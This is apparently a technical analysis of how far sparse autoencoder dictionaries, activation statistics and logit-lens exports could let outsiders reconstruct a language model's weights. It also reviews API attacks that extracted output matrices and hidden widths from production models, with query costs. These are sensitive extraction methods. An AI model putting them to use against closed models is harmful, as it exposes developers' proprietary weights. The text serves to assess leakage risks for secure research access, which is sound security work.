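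A latent's decoder direction can reveal a neuron's writing vector even when the latent is a misleading guide to what activates the neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined latent-neuron pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.8, without requiring the encoders to match. In 29 percent of these pairs, the neuron's value poorly predicted whether the latent was active.

In Gemma models, the normalization step before Gemma Scope's MLP site multiplies each dimension by its own learned number, which stretches the writing vectors. Shabalin and Piotrowski had to divide by these numbers to compare latents with neurons. An outsider without those 2,560 numbers would recover only the stretched vectors.

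Decoder directions are much less likely to match neurons at the residual stream, because many neurons from different blocks may contribute to one recurring direction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) examined whether a residual-stream SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had rediscovered neurons from earlier layers. It compared a random set of latents by hand with their best-matching neurons and found almost no resemblance in meaning. This weakens the case that decoder directions encode weights at the residual stream, but doesn't refute it, because the comparison looked at what activates each latent and didn't measure the angle to any weight vector.

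In GPT-2 small, each attention head's value vectors have 64 dimensions, so everything the head writes lies in a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. The columns of the head's part of W_O span that subspace. If a group of decoder directions also spanned it, one could recover the subspace from them, but not the columns themselves.

Specifying a 64-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space takes 64 × (768 − 64) = 45,056 numbers, and W_O for this head has 49,152 weights. The remaining 4,096 make up a 64 × 64 matrix, which is exactly the freedom that the matrix A leaves open. Knowing the subspace would therefore determine W_O for this head as far as any outside measurement could, although W_V would remain unknown.

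One could test for such a match by projecting a decoder direction onto the head's subspace and computing the share of its squared length that remains. A random direction retains 64/768, or 8.3 percent, on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The highest share across all 144 heads would typically be about 12 percent by chance, so a latent with a share of 60 or 80 percent would stand out.

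This shortcut doesn't work with the published attention SAEs, because they are trained on activations from before the head's W_O is applied. In the residual stream, all the heads write at once. GPT-2's 12 heads per block have a combined width of 768, enough to fill the stream, so someone who didn't already know the heads' subspaces would have to work out which directions belong together.

### Dictionaries from untrained models

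A different kind of evidence comes from models that have learned nothing. If an SAE gives good results on random weights, then good results can't show that it has captured what a trained model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained residual-stream SAEs on five variants of each model:

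| Variant | Blocks | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | random | random, but fixed for each token |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | random | trained |
| Step 0 | as they were before training | as they were before training |
| Control | trained | new random noise each time a token occurs |

The re-randomized weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix. The SAEs had 64 latents per dimension, with 32 latents active at a time, and were trained on 100 million tokens. For each SAE, a large language model described 100 randomly chosen latents, then used each description to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a passage activated that latent.

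For Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomized models overlapped, while the control was near chance. The trained model had a clearer advantage at the smallest Pythia size. Reconstruction quality was also roughly similar for all the variants except the control. Training some of the SAEs on a billion tokens didn't change the pattern.

Heap and colleagues offer an explanation that also makes clear what their result implies for weights. Suppose each input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists their strengths. Multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

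$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

If the input to a weight matrix W is a sparse sum Dz, with directions D and strengths z, then the output is also a sparse sum, with the same strengths and new directions WD. This holds for any W, trained or random. Experiments with artificial data show that something similar can survive a nonlinear layer, and suggest that random MLPs may even make their outputs sparser than their inputs.

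A latent's description depends on which tokens activate it, and therefore on z. Since z comes from the text, a random model can score well. The decoder directions are the columns of WD, so they change whenever W changes. Two random models could have latents for the same words, with equally good descriptions, but unrelated dictionaries.

The experiment undermines one argument for the weight thesis, that meaningful latents must reflect something the weights have learned. It doesn't show that the directions are independent of the weights. If anything, the formula suggests that they depend on the weights, but the dictionary contains only the product of W and D. The point about token embeddings also holds for an untrained model, where an SAE placed before the first block could reveal embeddings that are just random numbers.

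Direct comparisons confirm that dictionaries with similar scores aren't necessarily identical. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared SAEs for the original Pythia 70M and a randomized copy. Its similarity measures ignore a rotation of the whole space, so a difference in coordinates alone wouldn't count against a match. The two models' SAEs had little similarity, even at the same layer. SAEs from different sources for the original model were more similar to one another.

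Heap and colleagues also found a difference when they looked beyond the scores and measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. In the trained models, this spread increased with depth, as latents came to respond to more abstract patterns. In the randomized models it stayed low, because most latents still responded to only one or a few tokens. For example, a latent at layer 12 of the untrained Pythia 6.9B responded to the word "trainers", whether the passage was about coaches or shoes.

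The results also depend on the test. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, compared a trained and a randomized Pythia 1B. The trained model did only slightly better on automatically generated descriptions, but much better on identifying a concept from a few latents and on removing latents to rid a classifier of a false association. The randomized model scored higher on a test of how selectively the latents affect different classifiers. Part of the gap in identifying concepts comes from the models rather than the SAEs, since classifiers that used the activations directly reached 94 percent accuracy on the trained model and 84 percent on the randomized one.

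### From a base model to its chat version

Developers usually make a chat model by training a base model further on conversations, which changes its weights. According to McDougall and colleagues, earlier work at Google DeepMind indicated that an SAE trained on the base model can usually describe the chat model's activations without replacing a large fraction of its latents, while preserving reconstruction quality and the meaning of the latents. For Gemma Scope 2, they therefore started training each chat model's SAE from the finished base-model SAE instead of from scratch.

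One dictionary can serve two models with different weights, but this is weak evidence for the geometry thesis because the weight thesis predicts the same result. Further training starts from the base model's weights and often changes them only slightly. If a weight column changes by 5 percent of its length at right angles to itself, the cosine between the old and new columns is still 0.999. A dictionary made entirely of weight columns would then transfer almost perfectly.

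Successful transfer also doesn't show that SAEs trained separately on the two models would have the same directions. The Gemma Scope 2 pairs can't be used to test this, because each chat SAE began as a copy of its base SAE, which explains some of their similarity. The differences between the two SAEs could still reveal something about the chat training. Subtracting one SAE's parameters from the other's removes what they share, including most of what came from the seed, and leaves only the changes from the second round of SAE training. Those changes reflect both the model's new weights and the switch to conversational text, and these two effects can't be separated using the two SAEs alone.

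## Recovering linear maps from dictionaries and activation statistics

The simplest case for recovering weights from SAE dictionaries is a linear map, y = Wx, with one SAE trained on x and another on y. The dictionary for y can at best contain the products WD, where the columns of D are the directions that make up x. The dictionary for x provides an estimate of D, which someone with both dictionaries could use to try to solve for W. How much of W they can recover depends on which statistics come with the dictionaries.

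A limited search turned up no published attempt to rebuild a language model's weights from an SAE dictionary. The steps below are derivations that nobody appears to have tried on a real model, and experiments on SAEs only partly support their assumptions. One small matrix serves as the example throughout:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its input has two latents, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each is active on 10 percent of tokens, independently of the other and always with strength 10/3. (This strength gives each coordinate of x a variance of exactly 1.)

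### One decoder

A single decoder reveals the width of its site, and so the number of rows or columns in W. It also reveals the subspace that its directions span, but a dictionary with many more latents than dimensions usually spans the whole space. Dead latents make the span even less informative because their directions count toward it even though the latents never activate.

The subspace is informative when W has low rank, meaning that its outputs fill only some of the available dimensions. In GPT-2 small, specifying the product of W_O and W_V for one attention head takes 94,208 numbers, 45,056 of which describe the 64-dimensional subspace the head writes to. An SAE trained on that head's contribution alone could reveal almost half of the numbers needed to specify the product. The example matrix has full rank, so one decoder provides no information about its entries.

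### From firing rates to covariances

Statistics about the latents add the shape of the activations. The reconstruction is Df plus a constant, so its covariance is DΣ_f Dᵀ, where Σ_f is the covariance of the latents. If the reconstruction error is uncorrelated with the reconstruction, the covariance of the activations themselves is

$$\Sigma_x = D\,\Sigma_f D^{\top} + \Sigma_e$$

where Σ_e is the covariance of the error. The condition is reasonable for an SAE trained on squared error, because a decoder could use any remaining correlation to reduce the error further. It fails for SAEs that penalize the latents' strength, since the penalty makes reconstructions systematically too small.

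Firing rates and strengths give the diagonal of Σ_f. A latent that is active on a share p of tokens, with mean strength μ and mean squared strength s when active, has variance

$$ps - p^2\mu^2$$

In the example this is 0.1 × 100/9 − 0.01 × 100/9 = 1. The off-diagonal entries require co-activation statistics, which record how often and how strongly each pair of latents is active together. Without them, we would have to assume that the latents are uncorrelated, as they are in the example, where Σ_x is the identity matrix. In a real model, latents for related words are often active together, so this assumption would distort the covariance.

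The error term is harder to obtain. McDougall and colleagues report the fraction of variance that their SAEs leave unexplained. That fraction gives the total size of Σ_e relative to Σ_x, but not the directions of the missing variance.

For an SAE with 65,536 latents, Σ_f has 2.1 billion distinct entries, while the activation covariance at a site of width 2,304 has 2.7 million. A researcher who wanted the activation covariance would export it directly, which requires no SAE and leaves no error term. Permission to export "summary statistics" could easily cover it.

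### Two covariances and an unknown rotation

If an outsider has the covariances at both sites, W must satisfy Σ_y = WΣ_x Wᵀ. The matrices that do so are

$$W = \Sigma_y^{1/2}\, Q\, \Sigma_x^{-1/2}$$

where Q can be any orthogonal matrix, which means a rotation with or without a reflection. Reading from right to left, the formula first whitens the input, rescaling it so that it varies equally in every direction. It then applies Q and stretches the result into the shape of the output. The covariances determine the first and last of these operations. They can't determine Q, because a round cloud of points is still round after a rotation.

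*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) notes that whitening leaves d(d − 1)/2 of d² parameters free. At a width of 2,304, that is 2,653,056 out of 5,308,416, so two covariances determine slightly more than half of the degrees of freedom in W. They don't determine any particular half of its entries, because changing Q generally changes all of them.

In the example, Σ_x is the identity and

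$$\Sigma_y = WW^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_y^{1/2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}}\begin{pmatrix} 7 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.21 & 0.32 \\ 0.32 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix}$$

The square root is itself a solution, with Q equal to the identity. The true W requires a clockwise rotation of 18.4 degrees. Turning the input by 90 degrees before applying W gives another solution:

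$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix gives exactly the same output covariance as W, although no entry is the same.

If the map has no added constant, the means narrow the choice a little, because W must send the mean input to the mean output. In the example, W must send (1/3, 1/3) to (1, 1/3). Only the true matrix and a copy with its columns swapped do this and also match the covariances.

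$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The means are less useful in high dimensions than in two. At a width of 2,304, they remove only 2,303 of the 2.65 million free parameters.

*Identifiability in Unlinked Linear Regression* (Balabdaoui, Slawski and Steffani, 2025) studies inputs and outputs in separate datasets, with no record of which input produced which output. If the inputs have a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, or any other whose contours are ellipsoids, a row of W could be any vector that gives the right mean and variance for its output. More data of this kind wouldn't help, because this is true even for someone who knows both distributions completely. To find Q without pairs, an outsider therefore needs inputs with some other kind of distribution.

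### What sparsity adds

Sparse activations are far from Gaussian. When only the first latent of the example is active, the true W gives the output (20/3, 0). When only the second is active, it gives (10/3, 10/3). In the same two cases, the false solution with the −2 gives (10/3, 10/3) and (−20/3, 0). A list of the actual outputs would rule out the false solution, because no output is at (−20/3, 0). The covariance is the same for both matrices because a latent that pushes the output to the left adds the same variance as one that pushes it equally far to the right.

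Excess kurtosis, a statistic based on fourth powers, turns this into a method. It is zero for a Gaussian and large for a quantity that is usually near its average but occasionally far away. For independent latents with variance 1, Forré shows that the excess kurtosis along a direction w of length one is

$$\kappa(w) = \sum_j w_j^4\,\kappa_j$$

where κ_j is the excess kurtosis of latent j. Both latents in the example have κ_j = 5.11. Along either latent's axis, κ(w) is therefore 5.11, but halfway between the axes it falls to 2.56. Someone who whitens the outputs can look for the directions where it peaks, and these are the columns of Q. With Gaussian latents κ(w) is zero everywhere, so there are no peaks to find.

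Independent component analysis (ICA) studies this problem. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024) gives a proof of Comon's theorem, the field's central uniqueness result. If the latents are independent and at most one is Gaussian, then any rotation of the whitened data that makes the components independent recovers the original latents, up to order and signs.

Comon's theorem allows only as many latents as dimensions, but Forré proves a more general theorem that also covers larger dictionaries. If two sets of independent latents describe the same data, the direction of every non-Gaussian latent in one set must also appear in the other, though its length may differ. Balabdaoui and colleagues apply such a theorem to unpaired data. If the components of x are independent, non-Gaussian and of known variance, the outputs determine W up to the order and signs of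 its columns, provided W has at least two rows and no two parallel columns. The sign ambiguity doesn't arise for SAEs, because strengths are never negative.

Latents in a language model aren't independent, but uniqueness theorems for sparse coding don't require them to be. In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) consider data in which each point combines at most k of m directions, plus a little noise. Under two conditions, any dictionary of m directions that describes the data equally sparsely, with small enough error, must be close to the original, up to the order and length of the directions. The difference is at most proportional to the error.

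The first condition is that two different combinations of k directions never give the same point. Almost every dictionary meets it if the width is at least 2k. With 100 active latents and a width of 2,304, there is plenty of room. The second condition is that the data contain enough different combinations and enough examples of each. Garfinkle and Hillar's general guarantee needs

$$N = m(k-1)\binom{m}{k} + m$$

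data points. With 2 active directions out of 3 that is 12 points, but with 100 out of 16,384 it is a number with 270 digits. Real data may need vastly fewer, since the guarantee covers the worst case. But it can't certify a real SAE.

They also cover dictionaries that are too large. Suppose 10,000 true directions are arranged in a 100 × 100 grid, and the data contain enough points made from the directions in each row and each column. A dictionary with 12,000 directions that describes such data well enough must contain at least 8,000 of the true ones. This matters for SAEs because nobody knows the right number of latents in advance.

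A unique best dictionary is useful only if training finds it. *Sparse and spurious* (2014) proves that a sparse coding loss has a local minimum near the true dictionary, even with noise and outliers, as long as the number of directions is at most the square of the width. Training might still settle in a different minimum. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 directions in their artificial data equally common, BatchTopK SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but found only three of the directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, while TopK SAEs found nearly all of them.

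### Matching latents across the sites

Suppose both SAEs do find the true directions. Multiplying by W leaves each latent active on the same tokens but changes its direction from dᵢ to Wdᵢ. Because decoder directions have length one, an ideal SAE at y would store the direction eᵢ = Wdᵢ/‖Wdᵢ‖ and multiply the strength by ‖Wdᵢ‖. Dividing a latent's mean strength at y by its mean strength at x therefore gives the missing length, rᵢ = ‖Wdᵢ‖. With d matched latents whose input directions are linearly independent,

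$$W = \begin{pmatrix} r_1e_1 & \cdots & r_de_d \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} d_1 & \cdots & d_d \end{pmatrix}^{-1}$$

In the example the input directions are the coordinate axes, so the products rᵢeᵢ are the columns of W:

| Latent | Input direction | Output direction | Strength at x, then y | Ratio | Column of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 3.33, 6.67 | 2 | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | 3.33, 4.71 | 1.41 | (1, 1) |

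The strengths have to be in the model's own units for this to work. McDougall and colleagues divide the activations by a fixed number during training but rescale the finished SAE to undo the division, so ratios of strengths between their sites would be correct.

Pairing the two latents the wrong way round would give the matrix with swapped columns, which the means and covariances couldn't rule out. No other unpaired statistic could either, because the two latents behave identically. Real latents differ in their firing rates, the distribution of their strengths, and which other latents they occur with. An invertible W preserves these properties, apart from the scale of the strengths, so an outsider could use them to match latents between the two sites. Matching would be much easier with the texts that activate each latent, which a feature visualizer for both sites would supply.

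Matches and covariances can also be combined. Each independent match fixes what Q does to one direction, so k matches leave (d − k)(d − k − 1)/2 free parameters. At a width of 2,304, matching 1,152 latents leaves about 663,000 free parameters, an eighth of the number of entries in W. Without the covariances, the same matches would leave half the number of entries in W.

Extra matches can replace the strengths. If d + 1 latents match and every set of d of their input directions is linearly independent, the directions alone determine W up to one overall factor. Two decoders could therefore be enough for this, without any statistics, if their latents corresponded exactly and someone could work out which ones matched. Finding the matches would be difficult, but the decoders of large SAEs have far more directions than are needed, so the extra directions could be used to confirm a correct solution.

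In practice, the dictionary at y is unlikely to be exactly W times the dictionary at x, even if both SAEs train well. W enlarges errors in some directions and shrinks them in others (in the example, it multiplies their squared length by between 0.76 and 5.24), so training at y weights errors differently from training at x. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) gives a wrapper that transfers an SAE exactly to linearly transformed activations. It undoes the transformation before the encoder, reapplies it after the decoder, and undoes it again to measure the error. Ordinary training at y doesn't make these corrections.

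### Paired activations

Matching is unnecessary for someone who has activations at both sites for the same tokens. Ordinary linear regression then gives

$$W = \Sigma_{yx}\,\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}$$

where Σ_yx is the covariance between outputs and inputs, and Σ_xx is the same as Σ_x. In the example Σ_xx is the identity, so Σ_yx is W itself. It has four separate entries, whereas the output covariance combines the entries of W into only three distinct numbers. The method needs no sparsity or independence, and it works for Gaussian inputs too.

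Very few tokens are enough to determine W. If one token in the example has the input (10/3, 0) and the output (20/3, 0), the first column of W must be (2, 0). If another has the input (10/3, 10/3) and the output (10, 10/3), subtracting the first token's output leaves (10/3, 10/3) as the second latent's contribution, so the second column is (1, 1).

Regression can determine W only for directions in which the inputs vary. If the second latent were never active, any second column would give the same outputs on those texts. The choice of column would hardly matter to someone copying the model unless the model later processed texts that activated that latent. Directions with small but nonzero variance cause more trouble, since any error in the data has a large effect on the estimate there.

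*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov et al., 2026) proves a similar result for whole networks. Given the activations at every layer, one more input than the width of the widest layer is enough to determine almost every network in a broad class of MLPs. The proof recovers each nonlinear function's inputs from its outputs, then solves linear equations one layer at a time. If only the final outputs are available, the paper's general guarantee needs 2q + 1 inputs for a network with q parameters. For a single 2,304 × 2,304 matrix, with or without an added constant, 2,305 suitable tokens (a few pages of text) would be enough. This assumes exact activations, and rounding would raise the number.

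Sarangi and colleagues also cite two other 2026 studies on recovering the weights of frozen transformers, but these start from the models' answers to queries, not from an SAE.

### Latent values on public text

An enclave that never releases activations might still release latent values, for instance so that researchers can study when a latent is active. These values, along with the decoders, give an approximate version of the activations. If f_t and g_t are the latent values for token t at the two sites, the reconstructions are

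$$\hat x_t = D_x f_t + b_x, \qquad \hat y_t = D_y\, g_t + b_y$$

If both files cover the same public text, anyone can line up the tokens and regress one set of reconstructions on the other. This works without matching any latents, and the individual directions needn't be stable or meaningful as long as the SAEs reconstruct accurately.

Files of latent activations can be small. If an SAE has 65,536 latents and 100 are active on each token, storing a 16-bit index and a 16-bit activation for each active latent takes about 400 bytes per token. Activations for 100,000 tokens at two sites would take 80 megabytes, about a quarter of the size of one decoder at a width of 2,304.

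Per-token values aren't even necessary. If Σ_gf records how strongly each latent at y varies with each latent at x, then

$$\Sigma_{\hat y\hat x} = D_y\,\Sigma_{gf}\,D_x^{\top}$$

This is the covariance that the regression needs, and the rest comes from the co-activation statistics at x. A table of co-activations between two sites therefore reveals roughly as much about W as the paired reconstructions do. Separate tables for each site leave Q undetermined unless someone can match the latents. Anyone approving exports from an enclave would need to treat these two kinds of table differently, even though both are "co-activation statistics".

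### How errors reach the recovered matrix

With e_x = x − x̂ and e_y = y − ŷ for the reconstruction errors, regression on unlimited text gives

$$\hat W = W + \big[\,W\,\mathrm{Cov}(e_x,\hat x) - \mathrm{Cov}(e_y,\hat x)\,\big]\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat x)^{-1}$$

More text can't remove the second term because it comes from what the SAEs consistently get wrong. Its effect depends on the kind of error. In the example, three simple faults give quite different results:

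| Fault | Recovered matrix |
|---|---|
| The SAE at y ignores latent 2 | first column correct, second column (0, 0) |
| The SAE at x ignores latent 2 | first column correct, second column unknown |
| Random noise with variance 0.25 in each coordinate of x̂ | every entry 20 percent too small |

The first fault is the most misleading, because when the SAE at y has no latent for a direction, the outsider gets a definite but wrong answer. A direction missing from the SAE at x is easier to notice, since the reconstructions don't vary along it and the outsider can tell that W is undetermined there. If SAEs mostly miss the rarer directions, as they did in the artificial data, a recovered matrix would be least accurate for rare concepts.

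Recovering W from matched latents is also sensitive to errors in their directions. If an output direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the correct one, the estimate of Wdᵢ is off by about 45 percent of its length, even with the right strength ratio. Nearly parallel input directions magnify this error, because finding W then involves dividing by the small difference between them. For two input directions with a cosine of 0.99, the error grows about sevenfold. Fitting W to many more than d matches would average out some of the random error, but not the systematic error.

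Unstable latents matter much more for matching than for regression. If the direction of a latent at x depends on the random seed, there is no particular reason to expect a counterpart in the SAE at y. An outsider would have to discard the latent or risk a false match, which would add a wrong equation to the calculation. The stable latents may be enough on their own, since the number that Gerasimov and colleagues found at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is almost 14 times the width. No one has tested whether stable latents at one site usually have counterparts on the other side of a weight matrix.

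### Which matrices have dictionaries on both sides

With SAEs at three sites in every block, Gemma Scope 2 might seem to offer many chances to try this. But the sites don't line up well with individual matrices. Leaving aside the output matrix, which turns the final vector into token scores, each block has these:

| Matrix | SAE at its input | SAE at its output |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q and W_K | yes, before a normalization step | no |
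| W_V | yes, before a normalization step | yes, but after attention has mixed the tokens |
| W_O | yes | no |
| The MLP's reading matrices | no | no |
| The MLP's last matrix | no | yes, after a normalization step |

The input SAE for W_Q, W_K and W_V is the one on the residual stream of the previous block, so the first block has no input SAE for them. Transcoders don't provide a dictionary for the MLP's input, because their decoders describe its output. No matrix in the suite has an SAE directly on both sides.

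W_V comes closest to being recoverable, but its outputs reach the attention site only as weighted averages over the current and earlier tokens, in proportions an outsider doesn't know. The first token in a text can attend only to itself, so its output isn't mixed with others. But that token is usually the same start marker, so it gives only one equation for W_V.

For W_O, an outsider with latent values at all three sites could reconstruct the missing output side by taking the current block's residual stream and subtracting the previous block's residual stream and the MLP's contribution. The result would be noisy, because the attention contribution is only a small part of the stream and the subtraction combines the errors of three reconstructions. A normalization step also rescales W_O's output by a different factor for each token, so plain linear regression wouldn't be quite right.

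Some of the suite's transcoders already contain a linear map fitted to paired activations. These are the skip transcoders, whose additional matrix W_skip acts directly on the MLP's input:

$$\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

A skip transcoder's matrix W_skip fits the part of the MLP's output that the latents leave over. Without latents, the best W_skip would be exactly the regression matrix Σ_yxΣ_xx⁻¹. In Gemma 3 27B, W_skip has 28.9 million entries per layer. It isn't one of the model's own matrices, because the MLP it approximates is nonlinear. But it is trained on the true activations rather than reconstructions, so a developer who released a skip transcoder for a closed model would be publishing the result of a regression on the paired activations that an enclave is supposed to keep inside.

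## The output matrix, token scores and a final-layer dictionary

No matrix inside a Gemma 3 block has an SAE directly on both sides. The output matrix needs an SAE only on its input side, because the matrix's outputs are the token scores behind every answer. It has one row of d numbers for each vocabulary entry. Before it acts, a final normalization step rescales the residual stream to a fixed length and multiplies each entry by a learned number, called a gain. Since the gains and the output matrix act one after the other, a single matrix U can stand for both. With h for the rescaled vector, the scores (logits) of all tokens are

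$$z = U h$$

and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities.

### Recovering the matrix from scores

Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, and the rows of U are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1).

| Final vector h | Scores z |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0, 2) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 0.8, 2) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | (1.6, −0.6, 1) |

The last score is always the sum of the other two, so all the score vectors lie in a plane. Someone who noticed this would know that the width is 2 without seeing h or U. The score vectors of real models such as LLaMA 7B are also confined to a smaller space. LLaMA 7B has 32,000 vocabulary entries, but its score vectors span only 4,096 dimensions.

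Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, turned this into an attack. They sent a model more than d random prompts, stacked the score vectors into a matrix, and computed its singular values, which measure how far the data extend along a set of perpendicular directions. Only d of these are clearly above zero, so counting them gives the width. The directions that go with them span the same subspace as the columns of U, which gives U itself up to an unknown invertible matrix G:

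$$\hat U = U G$$

On six open models, the method found the width to within one, except for GPT-2 small, where it found 757 instead of 768. GPT-2 small's last few dimensions vary so little that rounding hides them. With the best G, the typical error per weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialized matrix.

Production APIs didn't return all the scores. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let users add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues gave four tokens a bias B large enough to lift them into the top five, next to the token R that was already the most likely. With y for a returned log probability, each of the four then satisfies

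$$z_i - z_R = (y_i - B) - y_R$$

A vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 25,000 such queries per prompt. Finding only the width takes fewer queries because it needs the scores of slightly more than d tokens. This method doesn't recover a constant shared by all the scores, so it can't distinguish U from a version with the same vector added to every row. Both versions give the same probabilities, however.

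| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of the width | Cost of the matrix | Error per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not attempted |

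OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response to the attack. OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the log probabilities it returned. A user who can still set biases can recover the scores by searching for the bias at which each token overtakes the most likely one, but the best search that Carlini and colleagues found takes 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25. Log probabilities have also become harder to get. In 2025 OpenAI was the only major provider that still offered them, and only for a handful of models.

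### The ellipse

The unknown matrix G leaves d² numbers open. The final normalization narrows this down because it places every h on a sphere, which U stretches into an ellipsoid. If h has length 1 in the example, the scores satisfy

$$\left(\frac{z_1}{2}\right)^2 + z_2^2 = 1$$

From this curve, an outsider could work out that the first token's row has length 2, the second's has length 1, and the two are perpendicular. In general, the ellipsoid determines UUᵀ, and so the length of every row and the angle between any two. Any other matrix of the same shape with the same UUᵀ is U times a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. This leaves d(d − 1)/2 numbers undetermined, the same number that the covariances left undetermined for a square linear map.

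Finding the ellipsoid is much harder than finding the subspace. Its equation has about d²/2 coefficients, and each score vector gives one condition on them. Carlini and colleagues carried out the calculation only on Pythia 14M. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, estimated the cost for larger models at September 2025 prices:

| Model | Width | Score vectors needed | Cost of the queries |
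|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | at most 4,650 (estimate) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million, if priced like GPT-4 Turbo |

The number of queries grows as d³ log d and the computing time as d⁶, so doubling the width multiplies the computing time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues timed the fitting in up to 256 dimensions on 64 CPUs. Extrapolating from those times gives thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model, though they warn against taking the figure literally. They accurately recovered the final layer of a model with a width of 64, except for the rotation.

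An ellipsoid that is hard to find but easy to check can serve as a model's signature. A trusted third party who knows the ellipsoid can confirm that a set of log probabilities came from that model. When Finlayson and colleagues tested this on four open models, each model's outputs fitted its own ellipsoid better than the others by several orders of magnitude.

### Rotating the whole model

No number of queries to the output layer can reveal the remaining rotation. Take any rotation Q and apply it to everything that the model adds to the residual stream, which means the token embeddings and the outputs of every attention part and MLP. Then build the reverse rotation, Qᵀ, into every matrix that reads the stream. The normalization steps don't interfere, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. At the end, the scores are

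$$(U Q^{\top})(Q h) = U h$$

In the example, a quarter turn changes the rows of U to (0, 2), (−1, 0) and (−1, 2). The final vector (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), and the scores are still (2, 0, 2).

*SliceGPT* (2024) states this as a theorem for models with RMSNorm, the normalization described above. *ARO* (2026) emphasizes that the embeddings, all the blocks and the output matrix must share the same rotation. LayerNorm, an older kind of normalization, also subtracts the average of a vector's entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, so LayerNorm models allow only rotations that preserve that direction. Carlini and colleagues cover both kinds of normalization in their proof that nobody can extract the exact output matrix from scores.

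Gemma 2 is a partial exception because its blocks also apply gains just before adding to the stream, where no neighboring matrix can absorb them. A rotated copy would compute the same function, but it would need full matrices in place of those gains and so would not fit the Gemma 2 design. In principle, someone who knew the design could use this mismatch to identify the original coordinates, but only after working out the weights inside the blocks.

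Rounding could also reveal which of the infinitely many candidate matrices is the model's own. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a developer stores weights in 4 or 8 bits, only one candidate would have entries that all fall on the permitted values. Finding that matrix is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

Training a similar model probably wouldn't help an outsider find the coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that models of the same design trained from different seeds compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. The evidence comes only from small models, up to Pythia 70M. If the hypothesis holds more widely, each training run produces its own coordinates, except for directions fixed by any embedding or output weights that the models share.

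### What a dictionary adds

The decoder directions of a residual-stream SAE are written in the model's own coordinates. By themselves they contain no link to the output matrix, but interpretability researchers often describe a latent by multiplying its direction dᵢ by that matrix, a method called the logit lens. The product Udᵢ gives the latent's direct effect on the score of every token. If an export includes the decoder D and the full list of effects E = UD, and the directions span all d dimensions, then

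$$U = E D^{\top}(D D^{\top})^{-1}$$

Suppose the example has two latents:

| Latent | Direction | Effect on the three scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0, 2) |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 0.8, 2) |

The effect of latent 1 is the first column of U. Subtracting 0.6 times that column from the effect of latent 2 and dividing the result by 0.8 gives the second column, (0, 1, 1). Together, the two columns form the original matrix rather than its quarter-turned version, because the directions fix the coordinates.

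For a model of width 2,304, an outsider needs the full effects of only 2,304 latents with independent directions to recover the output matrix. With 16,384 latents, the outsider could use the rest to average out rounding errors. If the effects leave out the gains, the calculation gives the output matrix without them. Either way, the outsider doesn't have to query the model or fit an ellipsoid. If the effects include the gains, the outsider also gets the ellipsoid, so it can no longer serve as a signature.

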